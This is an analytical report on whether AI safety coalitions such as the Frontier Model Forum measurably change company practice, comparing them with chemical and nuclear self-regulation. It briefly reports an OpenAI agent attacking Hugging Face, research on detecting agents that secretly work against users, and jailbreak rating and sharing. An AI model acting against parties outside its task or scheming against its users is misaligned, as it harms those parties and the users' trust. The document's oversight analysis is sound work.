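A coalition does not have to produce all the evidence for the policies it supports. A doctors' association can campaign for seat belts without running its own crash tests, because engineers have already run them. If safety bodies could speak only about their own research, small ones would have to stay silent on most important issues, and all of them would have an incentive to repeat work that others had done well.

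Meserole relies on outside evidence in this way when he argues that the latest models' hacking abilities should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, independent researchers predicted that the top score on a software engineering test would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. The test measures software engineering rather than hacking, but he also cites a series of real software flaws that AI agents had found since 2024. Readers can use his footnotes to judge whether progress was as steady as he suggests.

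Meserole's argument about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is less well supported. He warns that foreign developers use it to copy American models' abilities without their safeguards, and concludes that any effort to secure critical infrastructure "will be ineffective" unless the government also addresses this. His footnotes support the claim that such copying happens and that attackers have used DeepSeek, a model whose developer is accused of it, but they do not support his conclusion. A water company that fixes a flaw in its software is safer from every attacker who would have used that flaw, whether or not the attacker's model was a copy.

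Forum members that sell access to closed models would also benefit from rules against copying those models. The Forum published a brief on the subject in February 2026, so it has done some technical work of its own. The policy still needs an estimate of how much copied models add to attacks that criminals could already carry out with other tools.

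## What the bodies have produced and whether their members act differently

Frontier AI safety coalitions have published dozens of documents and awarded more than 80 research grants, but there is little public evidence that they have changed what AI companies do. They may have had an effect that is hard to detect, because most of them are young, companies keep much of their safety work secret, and laws, customers and accidents also influence companies.

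### A ladder of evidence

The evidence forms a ladder with four rungs:

- **Publication.** The coalition releases a report, test or tool.
- **Use by others.** Developers, governments or researchers work with it.
- **Changed company practice.** A developer does something it would not otherwise have done, such as adding a safeguard.
- **Less harm.** Fewer people suffer as a result.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The test has 322 questions that measure how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it is now available to safety teams, regulators and academics.

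Outsiders can easily confirm that the test exists, but they can confirm that a developer uses it only if the developer reports a score. It is harder to show that the test changed what a developer does, because a developer that adds a safeguard after a high score might have added the same one after a different test.

A fall in harm is the hardest result to show, at least for rare disasters. Suppose a coalition's work cuts the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 82% (0.98^10) to about 90% (0.99^10), so ten such years would be very weak evidence that the coalition had helped.

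If careful companies are more likely to join a coalition, its members will look safer than non-members even when membership has no effect. Suppose ten careful companies each test 80% of their models before release, and ten careless ones each test 40%. If eight of the careful companies and two of the careless ones join a coalition that does nothing, members will test 72% of their models on average and non-members 48%. The Frontier Model Forum is especially likely to attract careful companies because applicants need a record of safety work.

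A better comparison follows the same companies over time. If new members go from testing 60% of their models to testing 75%, while outsiders go from 40% to 55%, both groups have improved by 15 percentage points and there is no sign that joining helped. This comparison can still overstate the effect of joining, because a company may join just when it has decided to take safety more seriously. It can also understate the Forum's effect, because the Forum publishes much of its guidance and outsiders can adopt it.

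### What the coalitions have published and funded

The Frontier Model Forum published one issue brief in 2023, seven in 2024, eight briefs and technical reports in 2025, and eight briefs, reports and updates in the first seven months of 2026. The early briefs mostly define terms, such as "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). From April 2025, longer reports explain how to test dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors.

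The Frontier Model Forum published a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks in November 2026, but its members may not be using it yet. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, executives from five of the six member companies praise the scale, though none says that their company has adopted it. That is reasonable for a first version that is still open to comments. The Forum also plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

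The AI Safety Fund's average grant grew from about $333,000 in its first round to about $473,000 in its second. The Frontier Model Forum says it has "allocated more than $10m", and Meserole (2026) repeated that figure to Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, but the two rounds total only about $9.2 million. The larger figure may include money set aside but not yet awarded, or it may refer to the size of the fund, which is "$10 million+" in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

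The Frontier Model Forum requested proposals for its second round of grants in late 2024 and awarded them in November 2025. That is slow for this field, especially for projects that evaluate AI agents, because the agents may have changed a good deal between the proposal and the first experiment. One of these projects, by Apollo Research, aims to detect agents that secretly work against their users by monitoring the agents' behavior. Another, at Morgan State University, compares how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

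The fund's best-documented results are tests. Besides SecureBio's questions on viruses, it paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, written by Nemesys Insights. As of December 2025, Nemesys had not released them because it was waiting for a review of whether they could help an attacker. That delay is sensible, but a count of publications can understate this kind of work, since the most useful test may be one that only a few people can see.

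The Alignment Project awarded nearly four times as much in a single round as the fund did in two, but its 60 projects are newer. The UK AI Security Institute describes three of them:

- LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", in which one part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language, so people can follow the reasoning more easily.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying which rules and incentives would keep advanced AI under control. One question is what a system should remember and what it should forget.
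- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which should make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

The economists' project could also help with systemic risks that arise from interactions, because it deals with the institutions around AI systems already in use.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's website for the project listed no research results. This is weak evidence of failure, since the Institute announced the awards in February and projects can last up to two years. Even a good result will affect frontier models only if a developer adopts it. A company deciding whether to train a model with the Stanford method, for example, will want to know whether the method makes training slower or more expensive.

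The other coalitions have produced less, or have existed for too short a time to judge.

| Body | What it has produced by early December 2026 | Public evidence of use or changed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Guidance on deploying large models (2023); an incident database that is now independent | Access Now said when it left in 2020 that member companies' attitudes had not changed |
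| Frontier Model Forum | 24 briefs, reports and updates by July 2026; a jailbreak scale; about $9.2 million in grants through the AI Safety Fund | The Forum reports safety improvements at member firms but gives no examples |
| Alignment Project | 60 grants worth £27 million | Too early to judge |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Members' security tools; draft rules for SAFE | Uber uses the logging system it contributed, but built it for its own agents |
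| World Internet Conference programme | One report (November 2026) | Too early to judge |
| White House Accord | Deadlines for internal teams and outside auditors | The first deadline is 31 December |
| Paris Call | A declaration with a plan for common evaluations | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles | Ten principles | Too early to judge |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No published standards | Still a plan |

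### What is public about shared information

The Forum's information-sharing agreement may have affected company practice more than any of its reports, but outsiders have little way to tell. Felstead noted in 2025 that there were "very few public details" about how sharing between members worked. The Forum has since explained what information the agreement covers and how recipients may use it, but it has said much less about the results.

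The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. By May it was making the stronger claim that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe any of these improvements, or say how many warnings the firms had exchanged or how quickly they had acted on them. The Forum may have had new evidence, or it may just have chosen stronger words.

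Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers, and firms might stop sharing if the public could see whose model had failed. But the Forum could publish totals without revealing any technique or embarrassing a particular firm. For example, it could report that members had shared 40 jailbreaks in a year and that recipients had blocked 25 of them within a month. The totals would need some measure of severity, such as the Forum's own jailbreak scale, because a firm could otherwise raise them by sharing 30 trivial variations on one attack.

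### Did companies keep their 2023 promises to the White House?

Three years before the White House Accord, the Biden administration obtained a different set of voluntary commitments. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft, and publishing what models can and cannot do.

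*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company includes AI systems in its existing rewards for people who report security flaws. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Many of the questions were difficult to judge. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, while two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, since about half the final answers were yes. The whole team discussed the answers on which they disagreed.

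The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. Apple came last at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten other companies.

Part of this gap is circular because companies got a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and Wang and colleagues awarded that point largely for membership of the Frontier Model Forum. All six members received it, but only one other company did. Without the question about belonging to such a forum, the members' average falls to about 73.6% and the other companies' average rises to about 41.7%, leaving a gap of about 32 points.

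The rest of the gap does not show that the Forum made its members safer. The 2023 commitments included a promise to set up or join a forum for sharing standards, and four of the first signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum the same month. The promise may have led to the Forum, or concern for safety may have led the companies both to make the commitments and to start the Forum. The companies outside the Forum also do different work. Salesforce and Adobe, for example, mainly sell business and design software, and Wang and colleagues point out that some of the commitments make little sense for companies that largely do not develop models.

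Some scores are too high. Companies that make no audio or image models received the full score for marking audio and images as AI-generated, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%.

The scores were much lower for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they list Palantir at 0% in the first and 100% in the second. The Forum's members averaged 44%, even though security is one of the Forum's workstreams and the Forum had published a brief on basic security practices in July 2024. A company may have good security without disclosing it, so these scores measure disclosure better than protection. But for each question about weight security, at least one company earned a yes, which suggests that the others could also have disclosed something without helping thieves.

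The 2023 commitments also bear on systemic risk. Signatories promised to test for the effects of "system interaction and tool use" and for societal risks such as discrimination, as well as for biological and cyber dangers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave public evidence that their testing covered every listed area.

The study measured each company only once, which is its biggest limitation for judging coalitions. It cannot show whether Amazon and Meta became safer after joining the Forum in May 2024, or whether any company acted because it had signed a commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such a commitment, companies report what they have done, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

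### The AI Safety Index

A more recent comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they specialise in, and the Institute averaged the grades. The best possible score is 4.3.

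| Company | Forum member | Grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | No | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

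The four Forum members in the Index average 2.07, and the other five companies average 0.64. This is a fairer comparison than the White House scores because all nine companies develop large general-purpose models. But the Forum's members were probably more careful to begin with, and the Index has no scores from before they joined because its first edition came out in December 2024, when all six current members already belonged.

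The changes in grades since winter 2025 do not suggest that membership leads to steady progress. Among members, Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. Grades fell for three of the four non-members that had earlier ones. Members did somewhat better, but a few small changes among eight companies could easily have other causes, such as a new reviewer on the panel or the two indicators the Institute added for this edition.

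The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four belong to the Forum, so membership did not stop them from retreating from one of their most demanding promises.

A company can defend such a change because pausing alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. The Forum requires a review process that may delay a model but does not specify when it must, so members can weaken a pause pledge without breaking the rules. The retreat supports critics who expect voluntary promises to fail when they become hard to keep. But a company that gives up its pause pledge can still warn competitors about jailbreaks, so the retreat does not show that the Forum's less demanding forms of cooperation fail too.

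The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several weaknesses in its grading of companies. It relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies say. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, so two reviewers may grade the same evidence differently. Their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily see how much they disagreed.

Two of the indicators depend on a company's attitude to the Institute or to a particular policy. One is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. All four Forum members answered it, but only one of the other five companies did. The other is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. A company could oppose the ban and still take great care with its models.

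One reviewer, Zeng Yi, also co-leads the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme, and Alibaba Cloud contributed to that programme's report. Averaging limits any one reviewer's influence, but readers cannot check how he graded Alibaba Cloud. The Institute also admits that its section on current harms probably understates them, because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents. It says these measures miss harms such as concentration of power, so a good grade is not evidence that a company has reduced systemic risks in the interaction sense.

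### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have run safety programmes for much longer. The chemical industry created Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's main US trade association started the programme in 1989 in response to negative public opinion, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Member companies promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety.

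The best-known study of the programme, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested two opposing theories. Supporters of such programmes thought that shared codes and pressure from other companies would gradually make good environmental practice normal. Critics thought that companies would join to improve their reputation and do little, because nobody would punish them.

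The results supported the critics, since members' plants improved no faster than those of other chemical companies, and apparently more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Their study avoids some of the problems of the AI scores because it examined how quickly companies improved as well as how clean they were.

Lenox discusses three dangers that help explain such a result. Under adverse selection, the worst companies join because they have the most to gain from a better image. Under moral hazard, a company takes less care once it has the programme's label. Free riders benefit from the whole industry's improved reputation without doing their share of the work. Simply comparing members with outsiders can give the wrong answer, because adverse selection would make members look worse, while requiring a record of safety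 work probably makes them look better.

The chemical industry as a whole did become cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A trade association could therefore have taken credit for a fall in its members' pollution that it did not cause. AI coalitions could similarly take credit if models become harder to jailbreak because customers demand it.

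Responsible Care later became stricter. An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle answered the criticism by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that the industry had added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recounts that a federal report later credited research by him and Lenox with helping Responsible Care improve. He adds that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a place to negotiate new rules.

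This history gives some hope for weak AI coalitions, because a programme that starts badly can improve. But the improvement took more than ten years and outside research that embarrassed the industry. That research depended on data on individual plants, and nobody has comparable data on how often each AI company skips a safety test.

### INPO and nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a more encouraging example. American nuclear utilities founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the later transformation of nuclear safety as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one company's plant would turn the public against every plant in the country.

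Unlike a coalition that publishes advice, INPO sends teams to each plant to examine how well people run it. The teams include staff from other utilities. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls these evaluations "intrusive, comprehensive, performance based". The industry helps to develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. Ellis, a former head of INPO, says that plants receive numerical grades and that the utilities' chief executives hear the inspection results.

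A poor grade has consequences even though INPO cannot fine anybody. INPO can take its concerns to the company's board, which may replace the executives in charge. The grade also affects how much the company pays for insurance. In serious cases, pressure from INPO can lead a company to shut down a plant. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and after a review by senior executives, the industry gave it more authority.

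| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | No required outside verification | Expert teams visit each plant | None announced |
| Grades | None for safety performance | Numerical and confidential | None announced |
| Penalties | No explicit sanctions | Pressure on boards, changes of leadership, higher insurance costs and possible shutdown | None announced |
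| Public authority | Environmental regulators | A regulator that licenses, inspects and fines plants | EU law and some US state laws |

INPO also has a strong regulator behind it, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects plants and fines companies that break its rules. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1991 report by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, describes these powers. It also found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and that the Commission did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. It is therefore hard to know how much of the improvement came from INPO and how much from the Commission.

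In 2026 the Commission planned to reduce inspections at nuclear plants, partly because it considered the industry's safety culture extremely strong, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. If safety declines after inspections are cut, that would suggest INPO depended on the regulator more than its admirers thought.

INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it can still put pressure on a company because its inspectors have seen the plant and its board members know the result. A coalition of AI companies could also keep its findings private and still be useful, but only if someone outside the company under review could see the evidence and act on it.

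AI companies would find it harder to copy the nuclear industry's shared fate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the utilities supported INPO because they recognized that one company's actions affect them all. Most utilities also served different regions, so one that closed a plant for repairs did not lose customers to the utility that had inspected it. AI companies compete for the same customers, who can switch models in minutes. A safety inspector on loan from a rival would also learn trade secrets, so an AI version of INPO would probably need its own staff.

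### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested how well AI companies cooperate in an emergency. Raj reports in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that Hugging Face had to defend itself against OpenAI's agent, with help from a Chinese open-weight model instead of the leading American ones.

The incident revealed a gap in the Forum's information-sharing agreement, which connects six large developers but did not include Hugging Face. A channel among developers can help them fix their models, but it does not help the victim of an attack unless one of its members also contacts the victim. The Forum has said it wants to build other channels with governments and "relevant stakeholders", and companies that host models or run important computer systems would be obvious candidates.

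It is not public whether OpenAI used the agreement to warn other Forum members. If it did, those members could have checked their own agents for the same behaviour, and the agreement would have served its purpose. The Forum could later describe a case like this without revealing how the attack worked.

The Hugging Face incident led to a new form of cooperation, the Open Secure AI Alliance, but mostly among other companies, and the developer responsible did not join. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, an accident at one company led the others to join a single body with power over all of them.

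### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outside assessors could provide better evidence about company practice than any study of public documents. Two outside evaluators investigated the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, after details of the attack alarmed the field, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic said it would set up a similar programme.

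In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, would become "embedded assessors". They can work with some internal models, training processes and employees, and OpenAI says this includes deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

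Many safety researchers thought the access fell well short of Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

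These limits matter because an assessor may not know what to ask for. Suppose a safety test keeps failing, and an engineer messages colleagues to rerun it until the model passes. The official record might contain only the successful run, so an assessor limited to approved documents might report in good faith that the model had passed. Reading the messages or talking freely to the engineer would reveal the earlier failures.

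OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Some restrictions are also reasonable, because an assessor who could read every message would see personal matters and commercial secrets unrelated to safety.

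But three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

The programme still improves on the evidence Wang and colleagues had, because assessors can see unpublished company information. It differs from INPO mainly in who controls the inspection. INPO decides what counts as good performance and can take a bad result to the board, while OpenAI agrees on each assessor's scope and decides what is confidential.

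No coalition appears to have set minimum terms for this kind of access. The Frontier Model Forum published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025, but fifteen months later OpenAI still said that embedded assessments had no standards. Without common terms, a company that gives assessors wide access may reveal more problems than a rival that gives them little, and so look less safe. The auditors that the White House Accord's signatories must hire by 31 December will face the same questions about which employees they may interview, which messages they may read and who can edit their findings.
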